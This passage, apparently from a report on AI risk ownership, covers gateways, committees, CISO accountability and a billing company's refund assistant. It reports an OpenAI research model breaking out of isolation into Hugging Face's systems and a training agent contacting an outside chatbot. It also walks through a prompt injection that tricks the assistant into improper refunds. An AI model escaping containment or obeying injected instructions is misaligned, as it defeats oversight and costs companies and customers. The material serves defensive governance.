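A company that copies this division of responsibility can also reproduce its gaps. The product team may assume that the gateway stops prompt injection, while the platform team assumes that the product team has limited what an attacker could do. A gateway can confirm that a refund request came from the support assistant, but not whether the customer was owed the money.

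The gateway also becomes a target, because a flaw in it can expose every product that uses it. In October 2026, the magazine that published Coker's article ran a warning about high-risk vulnerabilities in a widely used gateway for language models. Product teams may bypass the gateway if it doesn't offer the model they want, unless the company blocks other routes.

The evidence for this arrangement is weaker than for product ownership because AWS's guidance offers advice but no results. The main argument for it is that it could save review time, but a company with only one or two AI features would save little.

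### A committee decides

Some releases raise questions that neither engineers nor security staff can settle, such as whether a contract lets the company send customers' records to a model. A committee can bring together the people needed to answer them. Technology Record's *Issue 40* (2026) recommends including leaders from legal, security, data, product and business teams. The committee should define who may make which decisions and continue its oversight after release.

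Lawyers and risk specialists might be left out unless the company assigns them duties. In a Deloitte survey of 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, only 11% named legal, compliance and risk staff as critical to achieving their objectives.

But committees are slow. If one meets monthly, a team that finishes its work the day after a meeting waits a month for what may be a five-minute discussion. Shared decisions can also leave nobody feeling responsible, so the minutes should name the executive who formally accepts the risk.

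A committee is more useful when it writes rules that let most releases go ahead without a meeting. Markovic describes a classification tree at the Brazilian bank Bradesco that sorts projects by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination leads to a risk level and a set of controls, so the committee would need to meet only about projects that don't fit.

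OpenAI separates advice on releasing a model from the decision itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025, leaders from several departments form a Safety Advisory Group. The group reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

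### How OpenAI moves a model towards release

OpenAI has described its process in more detail than most companies, partly because one of its research models broke out of an isolated environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages: research, use by employees and release to outsiders. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model advances, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI said it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and other models until it could meet its safety standards.

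Once OpenAI's staff start using a model in development, it can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and employees' internal messages, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and whether monitors can detect unsafe behaviour.

A model can pass such tests and still fail in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, once employees began using it, failed in ways the earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A company therefore needs someone who can withdraw approval as well as someone who can give it.

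OpenAI's experience also shows that detecting a problem quickly doesn't guarantee stopping it quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 the company announced it would halt a process if staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false. On 20 September, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. The 30-minute rule may not have been in force yet, or may not have covered this kind of alert.

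OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't build in a way to stop it.

These are OpenAI's own accounts, and most of the safeguards are for a company that trains very capable models. A company that rents a model can still copy the staged release by offering a feature to its own staff, then to a few customers and then to everyone, with a named person deciding at each step.

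### Should the CISO answer for AI risk?

Some advisers want one executive to answer for AI risk across the company. For *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer*, Alspach (2026) interviewed Ryan Whelan, who leads cyber intelligence at the consultancy Accenture. Whelan says that discussions of security usually lag behind discussions of growth, and that one person should regularly put the risks before the board. This executive needs real power and the board's support. Whelan doesn't insist that the CISO take the job, and expects whoever does to face "an uphill battle", because it involves asking colleagues to slow down.

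Cooper (2026), in *The new AI risk problem no one leader fully owns*, gives the CISO a larger role as the company's "enterprise trust authority". Others think this would make the CISO easy to blame, and TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that CISOs could be held responsible for incidents they had no power to prevent.

*CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (Erwin, 2026) supports that warning with a survey by Fastly, an internet services company where Erwin is CISO. In the survey, 73% of organisations said the CISO was ultimately accountable for a breach. But the work of managing incidents was spread across teams, with IT operations involved at 69% of organisations and cyber security teams at 64%. While 43% said ownership was clear, another 43% said it wasn't.

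Erwin has a personal interest in how companies treat CISOs, and the survey covered breaches in general. It also found that half of "AI-first" organisations lacked clear accountability structures, compared with 23% of the others, and that AI-first organisations took 6.8 months to recover from incidents, while the others took 3.9. Unclear accountability may have slowed recovery, but organisations that rely heavily on AI may also have more complicated systems to repair, and the survey results can't separate the two explanations.

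Deloitte proposes that the CISO help set the security controls without becoming "the default owner of the business outcome". Each important use of AI would have a business owner, a technical owner and someone who oversees the risk, with one person accountable for the result. The company would write down in advance who can approve, pause or restrict the system.

Both sides want authority to match accountability, but they differ over whether to give the CISO more power over products or to hold the people who already have that power accountable. Suppose a CISO reports in March that a refund tool has no spending limit. The product's executive postpones the fix until July to meet a launch date, and an attacker uses the tool in May. If the CISO owns the risk but can't stop the launch, the CISO takes the blame despite having warned about the problem. Requiring the executive to sign a risk acceptance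 before postponing the fix would let the board see who made the choice. Erwin wants boards to ask who accepted the risk in such cases, and whether the CISO had the means to deal with it.

The product's executive should own the risk of running the feature. The CISO should answer for the work that the security team controls. For example, if the team never tries prompt injection when it tests an assistant that reads customers' messages, the CISO should answer for the poor test.

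The CISO also needs the power to block any release that doesn't meet the secure baseline. The product's executive could appeal to the chief executive, who would have to sign the risk acceptance for the release to go ahead. A commercially valuable launch could still proceed, but there would be a record that the chief executive overruled the CISO.

### Dividing the work by technical layer

An older proposal assigns defence by technical skill. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, listed the points where an attacker could interfere with a machine learning system after its release and matched each to a profession:

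| Where the attack happens | Main defence | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Cleaning the data before the model receives it | Software developers |
| Sensors and other devices | Testing and reliability checks | Engineers who run the system |
| Network connection | Network defences and encryption | Network and IT security staff |
| Operating system | Access control and intrusion detection | Network and IT security staff |
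| Structure of the model | Formal methods, which check a system mathematically | Data scientists |
| Repeated attempts that adapt to the model | Changing and retraining the model | Data scientists and network staff |

The division is a sensible way to assign the work, since a data scientist may know little about securing a network. But Gupta and Dasgupta wrote before prompt injection and agents became common. They were mainly thinking of attacks that alter an image or other input so that a model misclassifies it, and they didn't yet think such attacks needed much more than ordinary security practice.

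Prompt injection can succeed even when every profession in the table does its job. Suppose an attacker sends the billing company's support assistant a message with a hidden instruction. The message is ordinary text, so the input check accepts it, and the network delivers it safely. Nobody has broken into the operating system or planted a flaw in the model, but the model follows the instruction and requests a refund with valid credentials. None of the jobs in the table includes checking whether the assistant should have been able to issue that refund.

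*LAAF* (2026), a newer framework for products built on language models, partly fills this gap. It divides accountability among model providers, companies that build or deploy the application, and internal or external overseers. It also requires accountability to last as long as the system runs and to show who decided what. But these categories mostly describe organisations, so they don't separate duties within the billing company, which both builds and deploys its assistant. The company can assign work by technical layer, but it still needs one person to answer for the assistant as a whole.

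### The support assistant, duty by duty

Suppose the billing company has a few hundred employees, a CISO and a small platform team. A product director runs the billing software business and is the assistant's risk owner. A product manager looks after the assistant day to day.

The company combines several of the arrangements. The product director owns the risk, the platform team provides the connection to the model, and the CISO can block a release that doesn't meet the baseline. The table includes the nine standing duties and also the independent checks that an agent with access to money needs.

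| Duty | Who does it | Who answers for it | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Product manager | Product director | Platform team, which compares the list with the keys in use |
| Named owner | Chief executive appoints the owner and a deputy | Chief executive | CISO |
| Identity and permissions | Platform team issues the account and keys | Product director | Data and payments teams |
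| Secure baseline | Security team | CISO | Product and platform teams |
| Retesting after changes | Product team | Product director | Security team, which supplies the hostile tests |
| Logs | Platform team collects them, security team reads them | CISO | Product and payments teams, on what normal use looks like |
| Switching off or going back | Platform engineer on call | Platform lead | Nobody before an emergency stop |
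| Incident plan | Security team | CISO | Legal, payments and support teams, and the model provider |
| Retirement | Platform team cancels keys, data team deletes stored data | Product director | Legal team, on what the company must keep |
| Independent checking | A tester from outside the product team | CISO | Payments team |

The product director answers for choices about what the assistant may do, and the CISO and platform lead answer for defences that other products also use.

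The payments team keeps the refund limit in its own software, where neither the prompt nor the model can change it. The team's engineers must agree to any new limit because they have to enforce it, but the product director is still accountable for letting the assistant use the tool.

An engineer who sees the assistant issuing strange refunds overnight should be able to stop it without waiting for a meeting. The governance specialists Elsayed and Jones interviewed feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no one clearly responsible for switching them off. A needless stop slows customer service for a few hours, which is usually better than letting an attack continue. The product director should have to approve restarting the assistant.

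Deloitte suggests measuring the share of agents that have an owner and the time it takes to cancel an agent's access. The billing company could measure the cancellation time by switching off the assistant's key during a quiet period.

A smaller company can have fewer roles. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes that small and medium-sized companies have at least a register of agents, a business owner, a technical owner, a way to stop each agent, and a process for changing prompts, models and tools. In a ten-person company, the founder could be the business owner and the lead developer the technical owner. They should pay an outsider to test an agent that handles money, because neither can check their own work independently.

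### The provider releases a new model version

The billing company has kept its assistant on one version of the hosted model. The provider now announces a replacement and says it will withdraw the old version in 90 days.

The announcement goes to the platform team, which uses the inventory to find every feature that depends on the old version. Each of those features is then reviewed. If the provider had changed the model without notice, a change in the weekly test results would have triggered the reviews instead.

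The product team sends each version the same 1,000 messages containing injected instructions. Suppose 3 messages make the old version request an improper refund and 12 make the new version do so. If both versions were equally easy to trick, a difference at least this large would occur only about 4% of the time, so the new version is probably worse at resisting these attacks.

Under the company's rules, the product manager may approve a new version if it performs no worse on the hostile tests and gets no new data or tools. This one performs worse, so the product director has to decide, with advice from the security team.

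With a refund limit of $20, the average loss per attack message rises from 6 cents to 24 cents. The director might reasonably accept that increase if the new version answers customers' questions better. The acceptance should specify the model version, the refund limit and the date the acceptance expires. If the tests had shown that the new version could reveal another customer's records, the assistant would have failed the baseline and the CISO could have blocked it.

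If nobody decides before the old version is withdrawn, the platform team may move every product to the new version on the last day, and the company will have accepted the change without anyone approving it. It is safer to replace the assistant with a contact form by default until the director has signed.

### Customer support asks for a higher refund limit

Some months later, the head of customer support asks to raise the assistant's refund limit from $20 to $200, because employees spend hours approving small refunds. This would change only one number in the payments system, not the model, the prompt or the code, so a review triggered by a code release would miss it. The payments system should therefore refuse a higher limit unless the request has a recorded approval.

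The product team estimates the worst plausible loss. Suppose the tool can issue 100 refunds an hour and an attack could go unnoticed for 12 hours overnight. The attacker could then trigger 1,200 refunds, which would cost $24,000 at the old limit and $240,000 at the new one.

The company lets the product director accept possible losses of up to $50,000, and the chief executive decides on anything larger. A change that takes a few seconds to make has therefore moved the decision from the product director to the chief executive.

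The payments team proposes another solution, capping the assistant's total refunds at $10,000 a night. The worst overnight loss would then be $10,000, less than before, and the product director could approve the higher limit. The security team would first test whether an attacker could get around the cap, for example by spreading refunds over several accounts.

The director could also introduce the change gradually. According to Markovic, AWS advises companies to start with human approval and give an agent more freedom only after it has proved reliable. For the first month, the assistant could propose refunds between $20 and $200, and employees would approve or reject each one. The company would then know how often employees disagreed with the assistant before letting it act alone.

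### If the owner has left

If the product director resigns before either request arrives, someone else has to take over the assistant, and that person may never have heard of it.

Microsoft's software for managing agents' identities has separate roles for the "owner", who is an agent's technical administrator, and the "sponsor", who is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it. Every agent identity must have at least one sponsor. When a sponsor leaves the company, the sponsor's manager automatically takes over.

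An administrator can set up the software to email the manager and any other sponsors about the change. Otherwise, the agents pass to the manager without notice, according to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*. The company's records would then show an owner for every agent, even though some owners wouldn't know they had the job. Microsoft also lets a company name a group as sponsor, which makes it more likely that someone is available but means that no single person answers for the agent.

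An automatic transfer is a useful backup, but a manager can't accept a risk without knowing about it. The new owner should read the existing risk acceptance and sign it again or change it. Until then, the deputy can lower the refund limit or switch the assistant off, but can't approve anything that increases the risk.

The refund limit would therefore stay at $20 while the request to raise it waits. The model replacement can't wait beyond the provider's deadline, and if no one with the authority to sign has done so by then, customers get the contact form. The company can avoid most of this by adding a question about AI components to its resignation checklist, so that the product director hands over the assistant before leaving.
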